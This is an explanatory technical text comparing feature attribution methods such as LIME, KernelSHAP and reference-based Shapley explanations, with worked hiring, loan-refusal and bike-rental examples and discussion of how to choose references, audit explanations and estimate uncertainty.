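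So LIME's defaults also give unequal numbers for a rule that treats its two features alike. This happens for the same reason as with QII, one of the Shapley methods in Merrick and Taly's table. LIME draws its copies from the same artificial pool that QII uses for its references, in which sex and lifting are unrelated, and then gives less weight to copies that differ more from the hired man.

### KernelSHAP as a regression

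Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's linear model has the same additive form as a Shapley explanation. They asked which weights would make the regression return Shapley values, and found that these do:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

M is the number of features, |z′| is the number taken from the explained input, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| of the M features. KernelSHAP is LIME's regression with this formula, called the Shapley kernel, and without a complexity penalty or LIME's bins.

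The formula divides by zero when no features or all features come from the explained input, so those two cases have infinite weight. The fitted model must therefore match the original model's output exactly for both the reference and the explained input, which means the attributions must add up to the difference between those two outputs.

For f_both, with a woman who can't lift, (0, 0), as the reference, the fit must return 0 for her and 1 for the hired man, so its two coefficients must sum to 1. The other two applicants each have a weight of 1/2 and an actual output of 0, so the squared error is smallest when the coefficients are equal, which gives (0.5, 0.5).

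| Applicant | f_both | LIME, equal weights | LIME, w close to 0 | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good lifter | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Man, not a good lifter | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman, good lifter | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Woman, not a good lifter | 0 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |
| Coefficients | | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

KernelSHAP and equal-weight LIME give the same coefficients here, as they would for any model with two features. This agreement does not extend to three features. We earlier compared a credit applicant who had a 28 percent risk of default with a borrower at 4 percent. An equal-weight regression on the eight combinations of their features gives 7.5 points to income, 10.5 to new accounts and 4.5 to the debt ratio. These add up to 22.5, and the fitted model predicts a risk of 23.5 percent for the applicant. The Shapley values are 8, 11 and 5, which add up to the required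 24. With three features, the Shapley kernel happens to weight the six mixed borrowers equally, so the coefficients differ only because KernelSHAP forces the fit to be exact for the applicant and the comparison borrower.

With more features, the two sets of weights also differ in shape. LIME's weights fall steadily as copies get further from the input. The Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a composite with only one feature from the input, which is almost identical to the reference, counts as much as a composite with all but one. For ten features, each of these has 70 times the weight of a half-and-half composite. The result is therefore hardly local in LIME's sense. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that the choice between the two kernels significantly changes how non-linear effects are credited to features. Other weights give other known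 rules for dividing a payoff, according to *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020).

Models with many features have too many composites to run, so KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of them. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that this gives unbiased estimates. They saw no sign of bias in practice, but warned that anyone who combines KernelSHAP with their confidence intervals is assuming the estimates are unbiased.

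### Near the input or compared with a reference

LIME describes how the model behaves around an input, while FAE explains the difference between the model's output for that input and its outputs for chosen references.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who earns less than 30,000 dollars and looks at nothing else. For an applicant who earns 15,000, small changes in income would not change the decision, so LIME with a narrow enough neighbourhood would give income a coefficient of zero. If we ask why the lender refused her and accepted others, income accounts for the whole difference. Both answers are correct, but I doubt many refused applicants would accept the first as an explanation.

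The contrast is less sharp in practice because LIME's default neighbourhood is so wide. LIME also compares the input with other inputs, but its settings determine which ones. Sarpong and Commey argue that every additive attribution method needs a reference, stated or not, and they list LIME's hidden choice as which neighbourhood counts as local. In the hiring example, the furthest point of comparison was a woman who can't lift, because "absence means 0", and the value of w determined how much she counted.

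FAE borrows one idea from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a companion method, SP-LIME, for people who want to judge a whole model but have time to look at only a few explanations. It picks a small set of predictions whose explanations are representative and don't repeat one another. Merrick and Taly suggest that the explain step could likewise show a few representative attributions, though these would all concern the same prediction, compared with different references.

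### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the connection between LIME and KernelSHAP to eight methods. In their framework, local function approximation, an explanation is the simple model g that best imitates f over a neighbourhood Z of the input x₀:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from Z

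The random change ξ produces a nearby input, and the loss ℓ measures how poorly g approximates f there. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off at random and use squared error. They differ only in how often they draw each combination. Several other methods use the model's gradient, which is how fast its output changes with each feature. They fit the same framework if the loss compares the gradients of f and g instead of their outputs. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over copies of the input with a little random noise added.

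Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least the distance between f and the simple models. This distance is the worst error that the best simple model makes over all inputs. The hiring table gives a small example. Every linear model misses f_both by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four applicants. The equal-weight fit spreads the error evenly, while the narrow fit is perfect for three applicants and gives the fourth a hiring score of −1. If f is itself simple, as f_male is, the distance is zero and the theorem doesn't imply any error.

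They illustrated the theorem with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from World Health Organization data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change counting as better. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when the features were set to zero, and gradient methods did best when random noise was added. The best method therefore depended on the kind of test, as it did when Chen, Janizek and colleagues tested marginal attributions on LendingClub loans.

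To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose that an explanation of a linear model should return that model's coefficients. For continuous features, simple gradients and SmoothGrad meet this criterion, but LIME and KernelSHAP don't in their setup because they return each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. The criterion suits people who want to know how the model responds to small changes. It seems wrong for someone who asks why two applicants' scores differ, because a feature with a large coefficient contributes nothing to the gap if both applicants have the same value for it. To answer that question, we want each coefficient times the difference in values, which KernelSHAP gives for a linear model.

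### Whether LIME gives the same answer twice

Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that LIME explanations involve sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists run-to-run variation as one of LIME's main problems, along with sampling that ignores links between features and a kernel width that is hard to tune.

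In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured how much LIME and KernelSHAP explanations vary with the random seed. He trained a random forest on census data to predict who earns more than 50,000 dollars, then explained the same 120 predictions several times with different seeds. The median correlation between the feature rankings from two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for KernelSHAP. The share of the explanation attributed to age varied about five times as much with LIME. Some of LIME's extra noise may come from its smaller number of queries. LIME evaluated 5,000 altered inputs per explanation, while KernelSHAP evaluated 1,500 combinations against 40 references each, or up to 60,000 inputs.

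LIME's fit is a more serious concern. Its linear model explained a median of 54.5 percent of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs within its own neighbourhood, and less than half in a fifth of cases. Patel had switched off LIME's binning for this test. With it on, the median rose to about 62 percent.

In his main experiment, Patel replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age range before the forest received it, using six different sets of ranges. KernelSHAP's attribution to age moved by more than its own noise in all six, but LIME's did so in only two. One possible reason is that Shapley attributions must add up to a total that depends on the prediction, so any change in the prediction must change some of them, whereas LIME's coefficients are slopes, and its intercept can absorb the change. Consistent with this, the size of the change in the age attribution correlated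 with the change in the prediction at 0.42 to 0.76 for KernelSHAP, but at only about 0.10 for LIME. Patel cautions that his design can't separate this explanation from others.

Stability also depends on the model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) computed a stability index for LIME explanations of several kinds of tree model. On a German credit dataset, a random forest scored 0.79 and a LightGBM model, which builds its trees one after another to correct earlier errors, scored 0.64. LIME scored lower than SHAP in every case.

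Several variants of LIME reduce the noise. *ITL-LIME* (2025) reports stability scores of 79 and 87 percent for standard LIME in two settings, compared with 97 and 99 percent for a variant called S-LIME. ITL-LIME scored 100 percent because it replaces the random copies with real cases, some of them from a related dataset. A method without random sampling always gives the same answer for the same case, whether or not that answer is good. Taking more samples would also make standard LIME more stable. Neither approach determines how wide the neighbourhood should be, and in the hiring example, which we solved without sampling, changing the width alone moved the coefficients from 0.5 to 1.

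### Checking explanations from outside

A company that explains its own decisions has an incentive to make the explanations look good. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect this. Their auditor can't run the model and sees only a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation each received, as rejected applicants might if they pooled their letters.

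Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define a local explanation as a region around the input together with a simple classifier that is supposed to imitate the model inside that region. The auditor must estimate how often the imitation is poor. Checking one explanation requires other people who fall in the same region, so the amount of data needed depends on what the paper calls locality, the share of the population in the smallest region. They prove that the auditor needs a number of people roughly proportional to one divided by this share, and that this many is enough. If a region contains one person in a million, the auditor needs millions of cases.

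Regions can be far smaller than that. In one of their examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that share is less than one in a billion. They conclude that groups of users can never be sure of such explanations in high dimensions, and that an auditor needs more access to the model. Explanations that pass an audit could still mislead in other ways, because the audit would show only that they match the model locally.

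LIME fits this definition at least approximately, but Shapley explanations do not. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say it is unclear which region a Shapley explanation would cover and which classifier it would contain. The hiring table suggests why, since KernelSHAP's fit returns 0.5 for two applicants whom the rule rejects outright. This is not an error because the attributions only have to account for the gap between the two ends.

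Shapley explanations fall outside the theory, but that doesn't make them easier to check. An auditor who knows the references and their outputs can confirm that the attributions add up to the right total, but how that total is divided depends on the model's outputs for composites. For example, f_both and f_lift disagree only about women who lift well. Their KernelSHAP attributions differ but have the same total, so a company that used f_both could publish the attributions for f_lift. Past decisions from the moving company's pool would not expose the substitution, however many the auditor had, but an auditor who could run the rule on one woman who lifts well would detect it.

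## A rejected loan applicant compared with accepted ones

In the formulate step of FAE, the person who wants an explanation chooses which other inputs to compare the prediction with. To illustrate this, Merrick and Taly trained a LightGBM model on data from LendingClub, the lender whose loans Chen, Janizek and colleagues used to test marginal attributions. The model predicts whether a borrower will default on a three-year loan from five features: credit score, address, income, number of recently opened accounts, and debt-to-income ratio.

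They then suppose that a lender accepts only the safest 15 percent of applications. One applicant with a high income gets a default score of 0.28, twice the average, and the lender refuses the loan. (The refusal is imaginary. The data record whether borrowers defaulted, so these people must all have received loans.)

### Two questions about one score

KernelSHAP explains this applicant's score of 0.28 by comparing the applicant with everyone in the data. Merrick and Taly instead ask why the applicant scored 0.28 when accepted applicants scored lower, so they compare the applicant only with accepted ones. The table gives their results for both comparisons and for IME, which weights every possible input equally.

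| | All applicants | Accepted applicants | All possible inputs (IME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the references | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Debt ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

Each column adds up to 0.27 and not 0.28 because of rounding.

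Merrick and Taly call the first two sets of attributions "quite different". They argue that without the contrastive question we would wrongly think credit score, income and debt ratio unimportant for the refusal. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since the 95 percent confidence intervals are at most ±0.0007. But the difference is modest, since recently opened accounts come first and address second in both columns. An applicant told only the main reason would hear the same one either way.

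The main reason, recently opened accounts, explains about three quarters of the gap between this applicant and the average applicant, but only half of the gap between this applicant and the accepted ones. The second gap is 0.09 wider, and credit score, income and debt ratio account for 0.07 of the difference.

The averaging rule in Merrick and Taly's Proposition 1 helps explain the zeros in the first column. If a fifth of applicants are accepted, the attributions against the whole pool are one fifth of those against accepted applicants plus four fifths of those against refused ones. We can therefore work out the comparison with refused applicants, which Merrick and Taly do not report. Refused applicants score about 0.16 on average, and this applicant scores higher because of recent accounts (0.10) and address (0.03), with the other three features close to zero. Comparing this applicant with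 "all applicants" thus mostly means comparing them with other people the lender refused. It mainly explains why this applicant looks riskier than those people, which is unlikely to be what a refused applicant wants to know.

A feature with an attribution of zero can still have an effect. When Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups, each with similar attributions, the debt ratio added 0.04 against one group and subtracted 0.05 and 0.06 against two others. These effects roughly cancel out over the whole pool.

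Merrick and Taly picked this case because refusing a high earner seemed counter-intuitive. Oddly, when the applicant is compared with accepted ones, the high income *raises* the predicted risk by 0.02, and the paper doesn't comment on this. Perhaps the accepted applicants earn even more, or perhaps the model treats a high income differently when it comes with many new accounts. The averages can't distinguish these possibilities, and an applicant who received only the list of numbers would reasonably be baffled by the attribution to income.

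The size of the accepted group is also unclear. The lender's assumed acceptance rate is 15 percent in the text, but an appendix table gives the reference group as 20 percent of the data, without explanation. The features may well rank the same for both. But a stricter cut-off would leave only safer borrowers in the group, which would lower its average score and leave a larger gap to explain.

IME is the only method in the table that changes the main reason, from recent accounts to address. The choice of references can therefore change the ranking, although using accepted applicants as references did not.

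### Where the idea of a norm comes from

Merrick and Taly take the idea of a norm from psychology. Kahneman and Miller argue in *Norm Theory* (1986) that we judge an event by comparing it with alternatives that the event itself brings to mind. For example, if Marty loved his aunt and tends to show his feelings, we may be surprised that he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. We are comparing what he did with an alternative we imagined, not with what usually happens.

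In Kahneman and Miller's model, an event brings to mind several remembered or imagined alternatives, some more strongly than others, and these combine into a norm. The norm is much like a reference distribution, which is also a weighted group of alternatives. But they stress that people construct the norm after the event, so each event has its own, whereas KernelSHAP normally compares every applicant with the same pool.

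They also argue that a "why" question implies that something normal failed to happen. "Why was John angry?" implies that he is normally not angry, and "Why did you refuse me?" implies that acceptance was normal. But this lender refuses at least four applicants in five, so the refusal is surprising only because the applicant has a high income. The best references for explaining that surprise would be accepted applicants with similarly high incomes, whereas Merrick and Taly used accepted applicants of all incomes. With the narrower group, income would contribute almost nothing, and the other features would have to explain why this applicant was refused when other high earners were accepted.

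In a study presented in 1981, Dale Miller asked student nurses and graduate nurses why they had gone into nursing. The students more often mentioned the profession, for example that people respect it, while the graduates more often mentioned themselves, for example that they like people. The difference disappeared when he asked why they chose nursing "rather than some other profession", or why they chose it when most of their friends did not. The original question had left the contrast open, and the two groups had apparently been answering different questions. A refusal letter that lists reasons without naming a comparison can cause the same confusion.

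Norm theory gives less support to the idea that people should choose their references deliberately. Kahneman and Miller say that people recruit alternatives rapidly and automatically, and that the process is almost impossible to control once it has begun. People can't sift out misleading alternatives, and a figure they know to be wrong can still influence their later judgments. FAE therefore takes the structure of a norm from psychology, but requires people to choose consciously the references they ordinarily recruit without noticing.

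### Choosing among causes

Philosophers have used contrasts to explain why we usually call only the spark the cause of a fire, although the fire also needs fuel and oxygen. Hesslow argues in his 1988 chapter *The problem of causal selection*, which Merrick and Taly cite, that the choice depends on what we compare the event with. We compare a burning barn with the same barn on other days, when it also contained hay and oxygen, so we pick the spark. Likewise, the references used to explain a prediction determine which features can count as reasons.

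Peter Lipton's 1990 work on contrastive explanation makes this a requirement. To explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite a difference between the two cases. Six new accounts may explain why a lender refused one applicant and accepted another who had only one, but they can't explain why it accepted a third who also had six. The single-reference game meets this requirement, so income got zero when we compared two borrowers with the same pay.

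Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask which alternatives people consider worth thinking about. A student who has failed a test is more likely to think that she would have passed if she had drunk less the night before than if a lion had eaten the teacher. They argue that people mostly consider alternatives that are more normal than what happened, and that "normal" combines what is common with what is proper. They think this habit is useful because it directs attention to things worth changing.

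In one experiment, people considered a case in which a receptionist runs out of pens after a professor and an administrative assistant each take one. Assistants are allowed to take pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that the professor caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant. How often each group took pens could not explain the difference, since both typically did.

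This helps explain the loan case, where acceptance is uncommon. Acceptance can still be the norm if the applicant believes that someone with a high income *ought* to get a loan. We can't judge from statistics about the pool whether that belief is justified, so those statistics alone can't determine the right references.

Merrick and Taly cite Hitchcock and Knobe for the principle that references must be relevant to the case, and illustrate it with essay-marking software. If the software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class. To see why, suppose the software adds the marks for argument to the marks for sources.

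| | Argument | Sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The B+ essay | 48 | 40 | 88 |
| Average of the whole class | 38 | 37 | 75 |
| Average of the A− essays | 48 | 43 | 91 |

Relative to the class, the essay's argument contributes +10 and its sources +3, which explains why the essay did well. Relative to the A− essays, its argument contributes nothing and its sources −3. A student who wants to know why she missed an A− needs the second comparison, because the first would suggest that her sources were a strength.

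Merrick and Taly compare the refused applicant with everyone the lender accepted, including the safest borrowers, which is like comparing the B+ essay with every essay graded A− or higher. Comparing the applicant only with people who barely qualified for a loan would match the essay example more closely. Lenders face the same choice of comparison group when they write credit denial notices, and some other methods choose references that are close to the applicant.

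### How far Shapley values match people's judgments

Even with well-chosen references, the Shapley value may not divide the credit as people would. Woodward (2026), in *What Explains Causal Selection*, argues that people choose among causes in regular patterns, often for good reasons. When an outcome needs two causes together, people tend to pick the less normal one, such as lightning rather than dry leaves as the cause of a fire, but Woodward reports that they tend to pick the more normal one when either cause would have been enough.

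Merrick and Taly's hiring example is roughly comparable to the experiments, though they didn't involve hiring rules. Under f_both, which requires both features, KernelSHAP gave most of the credit to lifting, the less common feature. This matches the pattern for joint causes, so people might find the unequal shares less strange than Merrick and Taly did.

Now suppose the company hires anyone who is male *or* a good lifter. Either of the hired man's features is enough on its own, so whichever we add first gets the whole difference and the other gets nothing. The two features always get equal shares, whatever references we choose. We would expect people to favour being male as the explanation, because it is the more common feature, but no reference distribution can reproduce that preference.

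Kumar and colleagues describe another mismatch, using an example of Lipton's that Tim Miller (not the Miller of norm theory) repeats in his 2019 survey of explanation for AI researchers. A species of beetle grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When we compare a long-winged beetle with a normal one, Lipton prefers temperature as the explanation, because neither mutation is necessary. Kumar and colleagues object that Shapley values divide the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

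If the long-winged beetle has both mutations and the reference beetle has neither and grew up at a different temperature, the credit is split as in Shapley's glove market. Temperature corresponds to Carla's left glove and gets 4/6, while each mutation gets 1/6. But if we choose a reference beetle that has the same mutations and differs only in temperature, temperature gets all the credit. The formulate step can therefore answer this objection if the person asking already knows enough to choose such a beetle.

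### The average prediction as a comparison

Tim Miller's main finding about contrast is that people explain why one event happened rather than another. Kumar and colleagues use this to criticise ordinary Shapley explanations, which implicitly contrast a prediction with the average prediction. They point out that the model may not return the average for any input, so the average may not be what anyone expected.

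Under the hiring rule f_male, for example, no applicant scores the average of 0.9. The loan model returns many different scores, so somebody may well score its average of 0.14. The average is still a poor comparison, because a lender that accepts only the safest 15 or 20 percent would very probably refuse that person too, and the explanation would then compare one rejected applicant with another.

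Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that FAE addresses a different question, "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?", where r is a reference. Each r can be a real applicant with a real score. But they object that someone still has to choose the reference distribution, and that the method still runs the model on composites unlike its training data.

The second part of this objection applies to any marginal payoff. The first part is fair, because FAE's only guidance on choosing references is that they should be relevant. FAE can also bring back the original problem. When Merrick and Taly average the attributions over all accepted applicants, the starting value is those applicants' average score of 0.05, which again may not be any applicant's actual score. Showing comparisons with a few individual applicants would avoid this.

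FAE answers the question "Why did you refuse me and accept them?", which compares two groups of real people, but a refused applicant usually asks "Why did you refuse me rather than accept me?", which is about another outcome for the same person. Kumar and colleagues note that even a desirable reference doesn't show people what to change, because each Shapley value averages the effects of many different changes. In the earlier three-feature credit example, new accounts received 11 points of the difference in risk, but replacing the applicant's six new accounts with the reference's one, and changing nothing else, would lower the predicted risk by 18 points, from 28 to 10 percent.

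### Who should choose the references?

Merrick and Taly leave the choice of reference distribution to the person who receives the explanation. *Shapley Explanations*, an online review, similarly says that the correct distribution is the one that fits the question being asked. This is sensible when one person has one question, but a loan refusal can interest an applicant, a lender and an auditor at once.

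Kahneman and Miller discuss a similar case from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips, because she wants to know why he is ill today and not on other days. His doctor blames the ulcer, because he wants to know why this patient is ill when other people are not. Kahneman and Miller conclude that the two don't disagree, since they are answering different questions.

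The parties to a loan refusal may also want different comparisons, and no single one is correct for everybody. An applicant whom the lender accepted last year may want to compare her new application with her earlier one. The lender may want to compare her with typical accepted borrowers to check whether the model is behaving sensibly. An auditor looking for unfair treatment may want to compare her with accepted applicants who have similar finances but live elsewhere.

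In practice the lender will usually have the most control, because it holds the model and the data about other applicants, and it could abuse that control. A feature gets zero attribution whenever all the references share the applicant's value for it. A lender that wanted to hide its use of address could therefore compare each refused applicant only with accepted applicants from the same area. Address would then get zero attribution, even if the model relied on it heavily. The lender could truthfully say that it had compared the applicant with her neighbours, and she might have asked for that comparison herself.

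Applicants should therefore be able to choose the contrast for their own explanations, but an auditor shouldn't have to accept either the applicant's choice or the lender's. Whoever calculates the attributions should disclose the references, or the reader can't tell whether a zero reflects the model or the comparison. Using several contrasts need not take much more computation than using one. Once a lender has calculated a rejected applicant's attributions against each person in a large sample, Proposition 1 lets it compare that applicant with any group in the sample by averaging the relevant attributions, without running the model again.

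## A bike-rental forecast whose average attribution hides the main factor

Averaging attributions over many references can cancel out effects in opposite directions, as it did for the debt ratio in the loan case. Merrick and Taly found a more extreme example in a forecast of bicycle rentals.

The example uses a LightGBM model trained on hourly rental records from 2011 and tested on 2012. The model has five features: hour of day, temperature, humidity, season, and whether the day is a working day. The forecast examined here is for 9 p.m. on May 8, chosen from ten random hours in 2012. The model predicts 210 rentals for that hour, which is middling because its predictions for the year range from about 0 to 600.

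The average forecast is 151. Using all the data as the reference, as KernelSHAP does, gives attributions of 47 for temperature, 7 for humidity, 3 for hour of day, 2 for season and 1 for working day. Hour of day had the largest attribution in absolute value in over 60 percent of the single-reference games, but a reader who saw only the attributions above would conclude that warm weather explains the forecast and that the time of day hardly matters.

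### How large attributions average to 3

Merrick and Taly sorted the references into five groups so that those in each group had similar attributions, a method examined in the next section. The average attributions within the groups show the effect of the hour, which the overall average hides.

| Group | Share of references | Average forecast | Hour | Temperature | Working day | Humidity | Season |
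|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 309 | −86 | 14 | −28 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 27.6% | 28 | 140 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 375 | −247 | 58 | 16 | 9 | −1 |
| 4 | 32.5% | 131 | 31 | 38 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16.5% | 128 | −57 | 107 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

Weighted by group size, groups 2 and 4 contribute about +49 rentals to the average attribution for hour, and the other three groups contribute about −46. Without the signs, the total is 95, twice the figure for temperature. Temperature's attributions don't cancel in the average because they are positive in every group.

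Merrick and Taly do not report which hours each group contains, but we can guess from the forecasts. Group 2, with an average forecast of 28 rentals, probably consists of hours in the middle of the night, which are less busy than 9 p.m. Group 3, with an average of 375, looks like the rush hour. Group 5 may include cold afternoons. While choosing their example, they noticed a 2 p.m. reference that differed from the example only in hour and temperature. The reference was much colder and had a much lower forecast.

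The average of 3 correctly reflects that 9 p.m. is a fairly ordinary hour for rentals, so the hour moves the forecast little from the overall average. It doesn't mean that the model makes little use of the hour. Merrick and Taly recommend plotting the attributions and checking their variance or interquartile range (the span of the middle half) before relying on a mean.

### Sampling references and joining orders

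In the approximate step, the analyst estimates these attributions from a sample. The bike model has only 32 composites for each reference, so its single-reference games are easy to solve exactly. For models with many more features, the analyst has to sample joining orders as well as references:

1. Draw a reference at random from the chosen distribution.
2. Draw a random order of the features.
3. Start from the reference and switch the features, in that order, to the values of the explained input. Run the model after each switch and credit the feature with the change in output.
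4. If desired, repeat with more orders for the same reference and average each feature's credits.
5. Do this for N references and average the results.

KernelSHAP averages the model's outputs over the references before it calculates any attributions, so the differences between references are lost. Because Merrick and Taly keep a separate attribution for each reference, they can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval without running the model again:

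mean ± 1.96 × s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the N attributions. The formula also covers the error from sampling joining orders if the analyst draws the orders independently of the references and the estimate for each reference is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated draws. Random joining orders give unbiased estimates because the Shapley value is an average over orders. If an estimator were always 5 rentals too high, adding references would narrow the interval but would not correct the error.

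The formula also suggests how to spend a limited number of model runs. Suppose the analyst draws k orders for each reference. If σ_R² is the variance between references and σ_O² the average variance between orders for one reference, the variance of the final mean is

( σ_R² + σ_O² / k ) / N

For a fixed total of N × k orders, this is smallest when k is 1, so it is better to draw a new reference for every order than to sample many orders for each of a few references.

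Merrick and Taly warned that nobody had proved KernelSHAP's regression estimates unbiased. *Improving KernelSHAP* partly answers this by proving that the estimates converge on the Shapley values as the number of sampled composites grows, but it doesn't prove that they are unbiased for a limited sample. In 250 runs on one census income prediction, almost all the error was random scatter rather than bias. The paper also derives a provably unbiased version, but recommends the original because its estimates scatter less. Using the original regression with these confidence intervals therefore seems reasonable in practice, even without a proof that it is unbiased.

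### How many references are enough?

Merrick and Taly first tried 100 random references, the most that KernelSHAP's official software accepts without a warning. Hour of day received −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. Half the width of that interval is 25.5, so we can recover the standard deviation:

s = 25.5 × √100 / 1.96 ≈ 130

To get the margin down to 2.5 rentals would take

N = (1.96 × 130 / 2.5)² ≈ 10,400 references

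The margin shrinks with the square root of N, so an interval one tenth as wide needs a hundred times as many references.

With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. Over the 8,784 hours of 2012, that interval implies a standard deviation of about 122, close to the estimate from the small sample. The five group averages for hour alone have a standard deviation of 117, so most of the spread comes from the opposing effects in the table. A standard deviation more than forty times the mean should make an analyst suspect that large effects are cancelling out.

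The small sample was also misleading about working day, which received 8, slightly more than humidity's 7 in the full comparison. The full test set put it between 0.6 and 2.0. (Merrick and Taly give an interval of −1 to 12 for the small sample. The formula would put the mean in the middle, at 5.5, and they don't explain the discrepancy.)

If we want to compare 9 p.m. on May 8 with the hours of 2012, the full test set includes all of them, so the average has no sampling error. An interval of 0.0 to 5.1 makes sense only if those hours represent a wider population, such as hours in other years. Similarly, a lender that compares an applicant with everyone it accepted last year has no sampling error from the references if the question is only about those people.

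Many users care more about which feature ranks first than about the size of its attribution. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, developed tests of whether the top-ranked features would keep their places if sampling error were removed. They also warn against sampling until an ordinary test gives a significant result, because each extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. An analyst who keeps adding references until the interval for hour excludes zero would make this mistake. Their two algorithms keep sampling until the top features are established at a chosen error rate. One uses a sequential test, which allows for repeated looks, and the other repeatedly calculates how many samples it needs to separate features whose order is still unclear.

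### Uncertainty outside the interval

The interval covers only sampling error, for one reference distribution and one model. In the bike example, temperature's attribution is 47 with KernelSHAP's references, 50 with QII's and 60 with IME's. The margins of error are at most 2.5, so an interval around 47 excludes 60, even though 60 is the correct answer for IME's references.

Retraining the model can also change the attributions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports an experiment with 50 models trained on the same data with different random seeds and explained on the same test set. The order of importance was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs, and for the worst pair it flipped about half the time. A confidence interval calculated for one of these models would not reflect its disagreement with the other 49.

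### The same applicant explained five times

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured both kinds of variation on four datasets: German Credit (988 people), Diabetes (392), ACS Income (45,960) and Give Me Some Credit (45,000). They trained a decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks on each dataset. To explain every prediction in a test set, they used 100 background rows, the number common in SHAP's official tutorials.

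They measured the explainer's contribution to the disagreement by keeping the trained model fixed and drawing the background rows with five different seeds. They measured the model's contribution by keeping the explainer's settings fixed and varying the training seed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while the explainer caused more on the two large ones.

The next table shows how often KernelSHAP results for a fixed FT-Transformer disagreed between runs with random background rows. An FT-Transformer is a neural network designed for tabular data. Five runs per person give ten pairs to compare.

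| Dataset | Pairs with different top three features | Pairs with different leading features | People whose leading feature changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

On ACS Income, the top three differed in 24 percent of pairs. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, so KernelSHAP's budget of 1,024 composites covers every combination of them. The choice of 100 background rows should therefore account for nearly all the disagreement there.

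The same runs look stable if we compare the sizes of the attributions. The distances between attribution lists almost never exceeded the benchmark Hwang and colleagues set for random variation. They suggest that many attributions are small and close together, so a slight change in size can alter the ranking. Some of the reported disagreement is therefore about the order of features that are practically tied. Overlapping confidence intervals would reveal such ties, which a letter listing the top three reasons would hide.

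Other changes are too large to dismiss as ties, and they can occur even when a prediction is confident. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk, but two runs produced top-three lists with no feature in common. Over five runs, the attribution to the number of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank varied from 2nd to 11th. This case was unusual, since the median applicant had three features that made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

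Using more background rows makes the top-three features more consistent but takes longer. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three features fell from 49 percent with 100 rows to 19 percent with 1,600. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 rows, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, 1,600 rows would take over two and a half minutes per prediction.

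Using the whole training set as background removed practically all the disagreement on Diabetes. On German Credit, the top-three lists still differed in about 9 to 13 percent of pairs for the neural networks. With 16 features there are 65,536 combinations, and KernelSHAP still sampled 1,024 of them.

### Why compressed references agree with each other

People often save time by summarising the background data with k-means clustering, which replaces many rows with a few cluster centres. Different runs find similar centres, so their explanations agree. But the centres form a different reference distribution from the original rows, so the Shapley values can differ too.

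The difference arises because comparing an input with an average reference can give a different result from averaging its comparisons with real references. In the bike data, for example, the average of 3 a.m. and 5 p.m. is 10 a.m. The two original hours might produce a large positive and a large negative attribution, while 10 a.m. produces a third value. Averaging references also moderates extreme values, so the unusual references that produce the largest attributions tend to disappear. The two methods would agree for a linear model, because its average attributions depend only on the references' averages.

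Hwang and colleagues compared such explanations with those that used the full training data. For the decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed in 89 percent of cases with k-means and 6 percent with random rows. An analyst who tested only whether repeated runs agreed would have preferred k-means.

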